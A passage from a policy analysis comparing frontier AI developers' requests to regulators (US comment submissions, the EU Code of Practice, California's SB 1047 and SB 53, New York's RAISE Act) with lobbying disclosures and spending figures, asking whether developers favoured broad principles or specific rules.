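Anthropic came closest to accepting a binding federal duty. Anthropic (2025) wrote that if there is evidence that AI systems pose critical national security risks, "developers like Anthropic should be required to test their systems for these risks". The government would first need the capacity to gather and weigh that evidence. NIST would work with intelligence agencies, defense agencies and developers to create the evaluations and a protocol for applying them systematically. Anthropic was therefore willing to let a government body write a fairly specific test, which counts against the claim that frontier developers as a group want only principles. But the duty was conditional, and Anthropic did not say in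 the submission how much evidence would trigger it or what the penalty for skipping a test should be.

After the White House published its finished AI Action Plan, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* praised the plan's support for safety testing but called for strict export controls and for transparency standards in AI development.

Most of Meta's submission defended models whose weights anyone can download, according to Platformer, and it warned that export controls on such models would take the US out of the race with China. A more flexible export control would not have answered that objection. The change of president does not fully explain Meta's position, since it had also preferred voluntary arrangements under the previous administration. In a March 2024 comment to another Commerce Department agency, Meta (2024) recommended that the government continue its work through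 NIST and the White House's voluntary AI commitments.

PYMNTS's roundup *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI Action Plan* noted that many of the large companies' submissions asked for consistent regulation in place of a patchwork of state laws. This is a request about which government should regulate, not about how specific the rules should be, since a single federal law could be more detailed than any of the state laws it replaced.

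### Where they asked for more precision

The same documents contain several requests for clearer or more exact rules. Google asked that any legal obligations for high-risk AI "clearly delineate the roles and responsibilities" of developers, deployers and end users. It also wanted a federal privacy law to define categories of publicly available and anonymous data, which developers could then use with less legal risk.

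OpenAI wanted NIST to publish "crosswalks" showing how its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing AI risks, corresponds to existing laws on matters such as health privacy. It also proposed a "presumption of adequacy", under which regulators could treat companies that follow the framework as already meeting core compliance standards. This is similar to the FSA's "confirmed" industry guidance. OpenAI also asked for clear criteria for which government data counts as non-sensitive, and for a single cybersecurity framework to replace the overlapping ones that defense contractors face.

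Some of OpenAI's most precise requests were for rules that would bind others. In the energy section of the October letter, Lehane suggested tightening the federal timelines for connecting new power capacity to the grid and enforcing them automatically when someone submits late. OpenAI was the one waiting in this case, and it evidently saw value in firm deadlines.

Anthropic also asked for specific limits on chip exports. At the time, a federal rule let buyers in a middle tier of countries order fewer than 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a license. Anthropic asked the government to consider lowering that number because smugglers might exploit it. It also wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to be required to sign agreements with the US before hosting data centers with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. Anthropic may well have been right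 about smuggling, but these rules would mainly bind chip sellers and foreign buyers, so its support for them is poor evidence that it would accept equally strict limits on itself.

The table compares the main requests.

| Submission | Requirement discussed | Specificity asked for | Who fills in the detail | Enforcement accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehane for OpenAI, March 2025 | Security of frontier models | Low: a "purely voluntary" partnership | Commerce Department, coordinating standards | No penalties; relief from state laws for those who join |
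| Lehane for OpenAI, October 2025 | Any future federal AI regulation | Broad objectives: "flexible and performance-based" | Bodies that write consensus standards | Accredited assessment, with safe harbors |
| Lehane for OpenAI, October 2025 | How NIST's framework relates to existing laws | **More precision:** "clear 'crosswalks'" | NIST | Existing laws, with a "presumption of adequacy" |
| Google, March 2025 | Technical requirements | Standards over "specific terms or thresholds" in law | Standards bodies and NIST | Voluntary evaluations |
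| Google, March 2025 | Responsibility for harm | **More precision:** "clearly delineate the roles" | The government imposing the duty | Liability for whoever controls each step; none for developers over misuse |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Testing for national security risks | Fairly high: a protocol for "systematically testing" models | NIST, with other agencies and developers | Mandatory testing if evidence shows critical risks |
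| Anthropic, March 2025 | Chip exports | **More precision:** a lower "no-license required threshold" | A federal export-review committee | Licensing, with more money for enforcement |
| Meta, March 2025, as quoted by Platformer | Export controls on open models | None: controls "would take the U.S. out of that race" | Not applicable | None |

In these requests, OpenAI and Google asked for precision where it would protect them or speed up someone else's work, and for flexibility where the government might dictate how they build models. This fits a desire for certainty and a safe harbor fairly well, and a concern for better safety methods less well, though that concern could still be part of the explanation. Anthropic is a partial exception, because the testing protocol would bind it too.

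### Bargaining over Europe's Code of Practice

Developers had specific wording to argue about in the EU Code of Practice, the voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. The independent experts in charge published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final text appeared in July 2025.

CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, objected to specific duties in the third draft. It complained that the draft still contained far-reaching copyright and transparency obligations that threatened trade secrets, and burdensome external risk assessments. Google raised similar objections in its Action Plan submission to the US government, dated two days after the third draft came out. It urged the government to oppose disclosure mandates that expose trade secrets and criticized "overly broad disclosure requirements" of the kind the EU was considering.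 Google also warned about foreign governments that require duplicate testing before a model can enter their markets.

The third draft of the Code required signatories to protect unreleased model weights to at least the third of five security levels in RAND's report, or an equivalent. The final Code replaced this specific minimum with a "Security Goal" that each company defines for itself, though it also includes a default list of controls. The change gave developers more discretion, but hundreds of other participants also commented on the drafts, so it is hard to say whose comments led to it.

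The third draft also moved large-scale discrimination from the list of risks every signatory must assess to a list of further risks for companies to consider. The compulsory list kept chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. This narrowed the duty without making its wording vaguer. Despite the complaints, the final Code kept the requirement for outside evaluation, but it exempted models that are as safe as ones already assessed, and developers that search for qualified evaluators and cannot find any.

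OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, complaining that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. Meta refused to sign. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the AI Act.

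These decisions are hard to reconcile with a simple preference for broad principles. The safety chapter sets many exact procedural duties, such as the five-day deadline for sending the AI Office a new framework, yet xAI chose it over the other chapters. Kaplan's complaint about uncertainty, taken literally, is an argument for clearer wording. The other companies had a practical reason to accept the detail, since refusing would have meant proving compliance in some other way. Their signatures therefore show only that they preferred the Code to that alternative.

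### What thousands of comments cite

A handful of submissions from the best-known developers may not be typical of what industry tells agencies. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of US comments on AI, covers far more commenters, but it measures what evidence they cite rather than what kind of regulation they favor.

The four researchers, at the University of Washington, searched federal notices for AI-related terms and kept 40 *dockets*, the files in which agencies collect documents and comments on a proposal. Each docket had to be strongly related to AI and to have led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. They obtained 13,698 comments. They then removed those shorter than two pages, which individuals had mostly written, along with mass-campaign duplicates and files without usable text. This left 2,664 comments,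 of which businesses wrote 709, more than any other group. (The main statistical table in the appendix lists only 26 dockets.)

Tran and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model to find the citations in the text, with separate instructions for comments that cite sources through links, footnotes or reference lists. They compared its output with 101 documents they had annotated by hand. About 80% of the citations it extracted were correct, and it found 81% to 90% of those marked by hand, depending on the type. They then sorted the sources into research articles, legal citations, government resources and websites, using automatic rules, a second AI model and manual checks.

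Longer comments contain more citations, so the study used a regression to compare commenters at equal length. The regression also accounted for differences between dockets and for organizations that commented repeatedly. A business comment of typical length had about four citations, so multiplying the study's ratios below by four gives approximate counts.

| Commenter | Citations relative to business, at equal length | Approximate number |
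|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society organization | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Government | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites, a category that ranges from technical reports to company blogs.

In comments of equal length, trade associations made about 3.3 times as many legal citations as businesses and 2.3 times as many citations of government resources, but they did not cite significantly more research. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write from their own experience while the associations that represent them make the legal case. If so, a developer's own submission may omit some of its most technical objections to a rule because its association is making them. This remains an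 interpretation, because the study did not match companies with their associations.

The researchers were partly looking for *information capture*, in which an industry gains control over regulators by supplying so much technical information that others cannot keep up. They found little evidence that public comments alone work this way. Businesses cited fewer sources and were not unusual in citing their own work. More than half of all self-citations came from 38 organizations, including 13 civil society groups and ten businesses.

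That result does not rule out capture, because the theory is partly about volume and the comparison holds length equal. The study's estimates imply that doubling the length of a comment multiplies its citations by about 2.4, so a company could match a university by writing twice as much. Information can also be technical without citing anything, as when a developer describes its own unpublished tests. Tran and colleagues also point out that industry has large advantages in other channels, including lobbying, the media and congressional testimony.

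Public comments' influence on rules is hard to trace, partly because agencies sometimes mention a comment mainly to show a court that they considered it. In a study of 854 federal rules, about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came without any change to the binding text.

The study by Tran and colleagues cannot show whether frontier developers favor principles over rules, mainly because the researchers did not record which policies each comment supported. A comment with 30 citations could support a strict testing protocol or oppose one. The researchers call businesses "issue advocates", meaning commenters who try to narrow the government's options, but they infer this from the amount and type of evidence in the comments, not from what the businesses request. The business category also covers companies of every kind, few of which are frontier developers.

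An older European study, *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023), does measure preferences. It analyzed 505 submissions to a consultation the European Commission held in 2020, a year before proposing the AI Act. Every type of organization expressed concerns about AI and supported some mandatory requirements. Businesses were less worried than other groups and more in favor of lax regulation, and the gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

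But lax regulation can be specific, such as a duty to file a one-page form by March 1, and a duty as broad as preventing all unreasonable harm could be severe. The consultation also took place before ChatGPT was released, and the sample consisted of organizations in the EU, so it is only indirect evidence about today's frontier developers, which are mostly American.

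## What developers asked for in letters on state bills

A company's letter to a legislator about a pending bill is clearer evidence of what it wants than its answer to an open request for priorities, because the company has to object to particular clauses that it may soon have to obey. Anyone can also check which of its requests ended up in the bill's next version. The most useful letters concern California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, its successor SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act.

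### SB 1047 and liability after harm

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test whether a model could enable mass-casualty attacks, to be able to shut it down, and to write a safety and security protocol, an early version of the safety framework. Under the July 2024 text, their testing had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not cause a catastrophe. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have written guidance that developers had to consider, and the state could have sued for large penalties before any harm occurred.

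On July 23, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if legislators changed it. It mainly argued that AI safety was too new a field for the state to enforce standards in advance, because the state might be wrong about what works. As evidence, Anthropic said that its leaders had spent months drafting the company's safety framework, yet applying it to a product launch still uncovered many ambiguities. Anthropic also objected to a clause that made developers specify their tests before training began, since a training run can last months and nobody can list every test that far ahead. The comments to federal agencies mostly lacked such specific objections, and this one supports the idea that Anthropic wanted flexibility partly because it knew more than the state about safety methods.

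Anthropic proposed instead that developers be required to publish a safety plan, but that the state not dictate its contents. If the plan fell short of best practices in a way that materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that this was fair because developers, unlike laptop makers, can train their product to refuse to help with an attack.

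Anthropic was less clear about what the state could do before a catastrophe. In its summary, the state could only require companies to publish their plans and be honest about following them. In its detailed list of amendments, the state could also act against a company that failed to implement its plan, or over an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer that published a plan and openly ignored it would therefore comply with the rules in the summary but break those in the detailed list.

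In Kaplow's terms, "best practices" is a principle whose content a court would supply after the harm. A company that only wanted to avoid accountability would probably not have volunteered for that. But liability is a weaker deterrent when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and lowers the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. It prevents $100 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But if the developer has only $20 billion, a court can take no more than that, so the safeguard saves the developer only $20 million in expected liability. A developer that cared only about money would not buy it.

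Other critics wanted the state to be able to step in sooner. In *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* (2024), the blogger Mowshowitz found it baffling that a company worried about existential risk would rely so heavily on deterrence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that year, doubted that developers would follow their own procedures under commercial pressure. In The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), he alleged that in 2022 Microsoft had given a few thousand users in India an early OpenAI model without the approval OpenAI's safety protocol required.

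### What the legislature changed

Wiener amended the bill on August 15, 2024. The table compares some of Anthropic's requests with the changes, as described by Anthropic and in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's supporters.

| Anthropic's request | Amended bill |
|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm | Civil penalties only for actual harm or an imminent risk; court orders still possible earlier |
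| Make the quality of the safety plan a factor in judging "reasonable care" | Adopted; "reasonable care" also replaced "reasonable assurance" |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but an existing agency took over its main powers |
| Remove the penalty of perjury | Adopted |
| Stop requiring developers to specify tests before training | Developers record their tests before deployment instead |
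| Set a firm threshold for when retraining someone else's model creates a new one: $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Fixed at $10 million |
| Drop customer checks by cloud providers | Refused |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents, not 72 hours | Refused |

Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on August 21 that it was still concerned that the attorney general could seek court orders to enforce the whole bill before any harm occurred. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* therefore overstated the change when it reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe.

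The biggest change in the amendments was to the state's power to punish a developer before anything had gone wrong. The amendments did not make every part of the bill broader. "Reasonable assurance" and "reasonable care" are both principles, though courts have spent a long time defining "reasonable care". The retraining threshold became a precise number, and the state gained the power to issue binding regulations for auditors, whereas the Division could only have issued guidance.

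In its August letter, Anthropic said that the new bill was about halfway between the original and its own proposal, and that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had got more than half of what it asked for. He counted eight of its 15 requests as granted, five as partly or mostly granted and two as refused. That comes to 70% if each partial success counts as half, and he put it at 75% or more after weighting the requests by importance.

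Anthropic also suggested that a prescriptive framework could make more sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two to three years, or between August 2026 and August 2027. Few developers have said when detailed rules would no longer be premature.

Anthropic got changes it had asked for, but that does not show that its letter caused all of them. Wiener acknowledged taking the company's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). But more than 130 startup founders had also signed a letter, circulated by the startup investor Y Combinator, warning that developers could go to jail, a claim that arose from the perjury clause. Wiener had already told an audience at Y Combinator that the Frontier Model Division might be dropped. Open-source developers had their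 own reasons to want a firm retraining threshold. Eight California members of Congress urged a veto on the day of the amendments, and some continued to object afterwards. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) credited the new text with "additional flexibility and clarity" but still found substantial problems in it.

### OpenAI, Google, Meta and the veto

OpenAI (2024) opposed the amended bill in a letter to Wiener on August 21. It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they raise questions of national security and competitiveness. It did not call any clause too detailed or too vague. In a later summary, the Future of Life Institute wrote that OpenAI had argued against third-party evaluations and incident reporting, but the letter mentions neither.

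Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized "what the bill actually does", according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, and that Congress was unlikely to act. Mowshowitz suggested a good test of OpenAI's argument, which was whether the company would support the same bill as a federal law. OpenAI did not address this in its letter. It did support some state regulation of AI, and that summer it backed a different California bill, on labeling AI-generated content.

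Meta's complaint was closer to the dispute over rules and principles. In a June 2024 letter, its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, accused Wiener of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Sherman pointed out that no benchmarks existed for the safety testing the bill required. He was objecting that the duty was too vague, since a company that has to pass a test needs to know what counts as passing. His objection could also be an argument for delay, because agreed benchmarks might take years to develop.

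Meta also objected to the burden on open-source developers, who might stop releasing models if they could be held responsible for what others did with them. More flexible wording would not have removed that fear. Meta's state policy manager told the Los Angeles Times that the bill was hard to "red line and fix", so the company apparently saw little point in redrafting it. According to The Markup, Google warned in its letter that the bill would make California one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI. That is a prediction about the economy more than a criticism of the drafting.

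Developers were divided over California's SB 1047. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that the state should probably pass it. Trade groups joined the opposition. In a joint letter, CCIA (2024) and its business coalition partners criticized the bill for regulating "the technology itself", but said they could support a later bill, perhaps one built on new federal safety standards.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message (Newsom, 2024), he focused on which models the bill covered and argued, in effect, that the rule did not match its aim very well. He wrote that a bill limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might become just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to basic functions of large systems without considering whether anyone was using them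 in a high-risk setting.

Parts of Newsom's message resemble the developers' arguments. He called adaptability "critical" and wanted regulation to rest on evidence about AI systems and their capabilities. But he also wanted severe consequences for bad actors to be "clear and enforceable", and he rejected OpenAI's main argument, that California should leave national security risks to Washington.

The veto message does not fully explain what Newsom would accept. He signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Like SB 1047, it covers only the largest models and does not account for how customers use them. But it dropped SB 1047's general duty of reasonable care and the liability attached to it. That may have mattered at least as much as the threshold, though Newsom did not name the duty or the liability as a reason for the veto.

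### Was SB 53 "extremely prescriptive"?

Wiener based SB 53 on a report by an expert group that Newsom had convened after the veto. OpenAI wrote to Newsom on August 11, 2025, while the bill was before the Assembly, but did not name the bill. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it signed the EU Code of Practice or a similar framework, or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI was about to qualify for this safe harbor on both grounds, since it had announced the previous week that it would sign the Code and had already committed to working with the federal evaluator, CAISI.

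This request seems aimed at avoiding duplicate work, which is reasonable. Lehane described the Code's requirements as similar to many that California was considering. A preference for less detail cannot explain the request, because the Code is much more detailed than SB 53. But the proposal went beyond avoiding duplication. California would have given a signature more weight than the EU does, since the EU does not treat signing as proof of compliance. An agreement with CAISI might not have covered the same subjects as the state law.

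Lehane also asked California to exempt smaller developers from requirements that large companies can more easily bear. This request is evidence against the theory that OpenAI wanted regulation to burden its rivals.

The enacted law contains a narrower version of the safe harbor, which does not cover the safety framework. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law or guidance document on incident reporting if its requirements are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then meet the state reporting duty by complying with the designated federal requirements.

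The strongest complaint about detail came from the Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft. On August 21, it called SB 53 an "extremely prescriptive and complex regulatory regime", citing the requirement that developers publish a plan containing ten detailed pieces of information.

The bill prescribed the topics a developer's plan had to cover. A developer had to describe its testing procedures, but the bill did not specify which tests to run, what score was too dangerous or which safeguards to add. BSA's practical worry in this part of the letter was that a published plan could give attackers a roadmap. A vaguer list of topics would have done little to reduce that risk. The enacted law addresses it directly by letting developers redact sensitive details.

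In the same letter, BSA also criticized the bill as too vague. It said the definitions of catastrophic risk and dangerous capability gave developers no "measurable threshold" to test against, and it asked whether the 15-day reporting deadline began when a company suspected an incident, reasonably believed one had occurred, or confirmed it. Both points are good ones, and addressing them would have made the law more specific.

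Encode (2025), an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, led 22 other organizations in asking Governor Newsom to sign it. In response to the criticism that the bill was prescriptive, they wrote that it did not "prescribe specific technical standards" and simply required companies to be transparent about their approaches. They were right about technical standards, but the bill requires more than transparency. A company also has to follow the plan it publishes and can be fined if it does not.

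Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, praising it for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" that had "plagued" SB 1047. Anthropic had described SB 1047 less harshly in August 2024, when it said the bill's safety plans were flexible and their details were up to the companies. The bill did contain at least one technical mandate, that developers be able to shut a model down, but Anthropic's main concern at the time was enforcement.

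Anthropic and BSA were also judging different versions of the bill. Wiener was negotiating with technology companies in late August, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025). Legislators amended the bill on September 5, after BSA's letter and three days before Anthropic's endorsement.

| Subject | Bill in August, as BSA described it | Enacted law |
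|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Ten topics, published | Ten topics, published |
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million |
| Outside audits | From January 2030 | None |
| Cyberattacks | Any that a model conducts or assists in | Only those without meaningful human oversight |
| Unauthorized access to model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if serious harm results |
| A model's first dangerous capability | Reportable | Not reportable |
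| Deadline for reports | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | The same |

Legislators kept the ten topics, which BSA had called prescriptive, but conceded on audits and on definitions that BSA considered too broad. Some concessions went further than BSA's examples required. BSA had worried about an employee who briefly gained access to model weights through a clerical error. The new wording excludes that case, but also deliberate thefts that have not yet hurt anyone.

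BSA also called the 15-day deadline unreasonable. Anthropic had asked for exactly that deadline in SB 1047 the year before.

In 2024, Anthropic proposed holding developers to plans they write themselves and making them share liability when an inadequate plan contributes to a catastrophe. SB 53 largely adopts the first part but omits the second, although victims can still sue under ordinary negligence law. Anthropic warned Newsom in August 2024 that transparency alone could let companies declare very weak practices and face little more than public disapproval. It endorsed SB 53 anyway, perhaps because it preferred a modest law to none.

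### How New York rewrote the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google and Meta opposed it through trade groups, and lists Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and the Computer & Communications Industry Association as acting for Meta. A group with ties to Google argued that the bill could conflict with federal policy and that its restrictions were too broad. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also publicly criticized the bill's breadth and worried about its effect on smaller companies.

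Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The table compares the text they passed in June with the final law.

| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Final law | Who had raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | More than $100 million spent on computing power to train frontier models | More than $500 million in yearly revenue, for most duties | Clark, on smaller companies |
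| Basic safety duty | Use appropriate safeguards; do not deploy a model that creates an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | Describe in detail how the company handles ten topics, and follow that plan | Trade groups, on broad restrictions |
| Size of harm | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | No known company request |
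| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it clearly increases the risk of critical harm | Reportable only if serious harm results | BSA, on similar wording in SB 53 |
| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 in an emergency | Clark, on breadth; Anthropic had opposed 72 hours in SB 1047 |
| Oversight | Attorney general and homeland security division | Attorney general, plus a new office that can write regulations | No known company request |
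| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | No known company request |

The evidence in the last column is mostly circumstantial. Companies that work through trade groups leave less evidence of what each one wanted. Much of the new wording came from SB 53, which California had enacted in September, so Hochul had a ready-made text that the industry had already started preparing to follow. Any developer covered by both laws would save work if the two matched, whatever it thought of the original bill.

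The most important change was the removal of the ban on deployments that create an "unreasonable risk." That ban was about as broad as a principle can be. If developers simply favored principles, they should have liked it, since it left them free to choose every test and safeguard. But it also let the attorney general argue in court that a developer had chosen badly. The final law requires more detailed paperwork but imposes no general duty to be safe enough.

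The industry did not get everything it wanted in New York. The lower casualty threshold means the law covers more disasters, and an office that can write regulations may add detail that developers dislike. A company that mainly wanted to control how its duties were interpreted would have preferred the law without that office.

### How many objections concern specificity?

The table sorts the objections in four letters by their main reason. It covers the 15 amendments Anthropic requested in July 2024, the five concerns listed at the start of BSA's letter, and the one central request in each OpenAI letter. It omits Anthropic's August letter, which repeats several of the July amendments.

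| Letter | Too specific | Too vague | Wrong level of government | Liability or enforcement | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on SB 1047 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| OpenAI on SB 1047 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI to Newsom, 2025 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| BSA on SB 53 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **2** | **6** | **3** | **5** | **6** |

Only eight of the 22 objections mainly concern specificity, and in six of those eight the developers asked for more of it. Anthropic asked for less detail once, on testing procedures. It asked for clearer text on retraining, the definition of critical harm, and whether outsiders could test a model before the developer had. It also wanted to abolish the Frontier Model Division, whose mandate it called "broad yet vague". The "other" column includes requests to change a rule without making it less precise, such as replacing a 72-hour deadline with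 a 15-day one.

Sorting these requests involves judgment. Anthropic also defended its requests on the Division and on enforcement before harm by calling the bill too prescriptive. If both were listed under "too specific", that column's total would rise to four and "too vague" would fall to five. The count also gives a technical correction the same weight as a demand to abolish an agency. Counting Meta's quoted objections to SB 1047 would add one entry under "too vague", for the missing benchmarks, and one under liability, for open-source models.

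Part of the confusion arises because companies used "prescriptive" for several different complaints. BSA meant that a bill contained a long list of topics. Anthropic usually meant that an agency could decide what counted as adequate and punish a developer before any harm occurred. A legislature could satisfy BSA by shortening the list, but Anthropic's complaint would remain as long as the agency kept that power.

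## What lobbying disclosures and political spending show

Letters on bills show what a company wanted but not how hard it pushed. Lobbyists in Washington, Brussels and many state capitals have to report some of their work to the government. These reports cover far more of a company's lobbying than the few letters that become public, but they give much less detail about each request.

### What lobbyists have to report

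Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company with its own federal lobbyists files a report every quarter. It estimates its spending, lists the issues and sometimes the bills it lobbied on, and names its lobbyists and the parts of government they contacted. It does not have to say whether it supported a bill, which clause it wanted to change or what wording it proposed. The Act exempts replies to published requests for comments, so the developers' submissions on the AI Action Plan did not count as lobbying.

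Organizations in the EU Transparency Register update their entries once a year. They give their lobbying costs as a range, the number of people involved and the EU laws and proposals they follow, but not the amendments they want. Senior officials and members of the European Parliament separately publish their meetings with lobbyists. *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026) describes a Financial Times analysis that compared the Register with those meeting records and found that Google and its subsidiaries had held 302 meetings with EU decision-makers since the 2024 European elections, more than any single European company. Google also lobbies the EU on subjects such as competition and advertising, so the total does not show how many meetings were about AI.

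Lobbyists in California and New York report their clients, payments and the bills they worked on, and New York's records include the lobbying contracts themselves. Colorado and Iowa also require lobbyists to declare whether they are for or against a bill, but that declaration would not show whether an opponent found the bill too detailed or too vague.

### One filing, line by line

In its *Lobbying Report* (2026), OpenAI estimated that it spent $890,000 on lobbying from October to December 2025, rounded to the nearest $10,000 as the form requires. Filers can choose among three accounting methods, two of which use definitions from tax law, so two companies' totals may not cover quite the same activities.

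The form then has a page for each general issue, and OpenAI filled in three, for computing, copyright, and science and technology. Filers list their specific lobbying issues on line 16. On the computing page, OpenAI wrote "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright". Its entries on the other two pages are just as brief, and it didn't name a bill on any of the three.

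According to line 17, OpenAI's lobbyists contacted the House and Senate on all three subjects, the White House on two, and the Commerce and Labor departments on science and technology. Line 18 names the four lobbyists, two of whom worked on copyright.

That same quarter, Lehane sent the White House OpenAI's October letter requesting flexible regulation and preemption. The form does not record whether the lobbyists repeated either request in their meetings. Their contact with the Commerce Department may have concerned Lehane's proposal for partnerships with CAISI, the department's evaluator, but Commerce also controls chip exports, and the form does not distinguish between the two issues.

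Anthropic gives more detail. The first issue page of its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June has 25 entries and names 12 numbered bills, including the Chip Security Act and the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act. After most of them, Anthropic wrote only "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence", without identifying the provisions or its view of them. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the previous quarter lists past government jobs for three of its lobbyists, one of whom had been a House member's deputy chief of staff until that January. The reports therefore show a good deal about Anthropic's contacts in Congress, but not what it asked them for.

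### How much the companies spent

The table compares spending in the second half of 2025 with the first half of 2026. The 2025 totals combine quarterly figures from two Axios articles, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). Most of the 2026 totals appear in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting.

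| Company | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 | April–June 2026 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $12.3 million | $13.1 million | $5.99 million |
| Google | $7.0 million | About $6.5 million | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | $4.4 million | About $5 million | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | About $1.8 million | $3.53 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $1.8 million | $2.22 million | $1.2 million |

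Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. OpenAI spent nearly $3 million that year and Anthropic $3.1 million. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta again spent the most among big technology companies, at $5.9 million, according to Gold (2026) in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

Totals for the same company can differ depending on what the compiler includes. Google's parent, Alphabet, files through several subsidiaries, including Google and YouTube (Fortune, 2026). For the second quarter of 2026, Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports $5.3 million for Alphabet, while the table lists $3.57 million for Google. By the wider count, Alphabet spent $13.1 million in 2025 and $9.4 million in the first half of 2026.

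Estimates for the third quarter of 2026 differ more. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million combined, while the Albanian news site 24 Orë, in *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), gives nearly $6 million. POGO reports a 23% rise from the second quarter, which implies a total of about $6.1 million for that quarter, whereas Issue One's figures for the same three companies add up to only $4.4 million. POGO may be adding the income that outside lobbying firms report to the companies' own totals, which could count some payments twice, but spending rose on either count.

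Anthropic's spending grew fastest, but much of the growth may have had little to do with safety regulation. In the first quarter of 2026, the company was in a dispute with the Pentagon over acceptable military uses of its models, and its lobbying filing covered procurement and acceptable use policy (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026). In June, Commerce Department export controls led to Anthropic's models going offline and a scramble to negotiate (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). A company in either situation would hire lobbyists regardless of its views on rules and principles.

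Each company reports one total for all its lobbying, so nobody can calculate from the forms how much it spent on AI. Almost every entry for OpenAI and Anthropic concerns AI or the infrastructure it needs, so their totals are reasonable upper estimates. The total is a poor estimate for Meta, whose lobbyists also worked on child safety, encryption, privacy and cross-border data flows, and for Microsoft, whose lobbyists also worked on tax and digital trade.

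Researchers can search lobbying filings for words such as "artificial intelligence" and count the lobbyists who mention them. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) uses this method and finds that lobbyist activity on AI issues grew by 265% in three years. But the result depends on the search terms, and the 2026 count includes lobbying on data centers, which Public Citizen's 2024 study left out. Keenan Austin Reed, who runs a lobbying firm, told Bloomberg Government that "there is no such thing as an AI client", because every industry now has an interest in the technology.

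### Super PACs and the campaign against the RAISE Act

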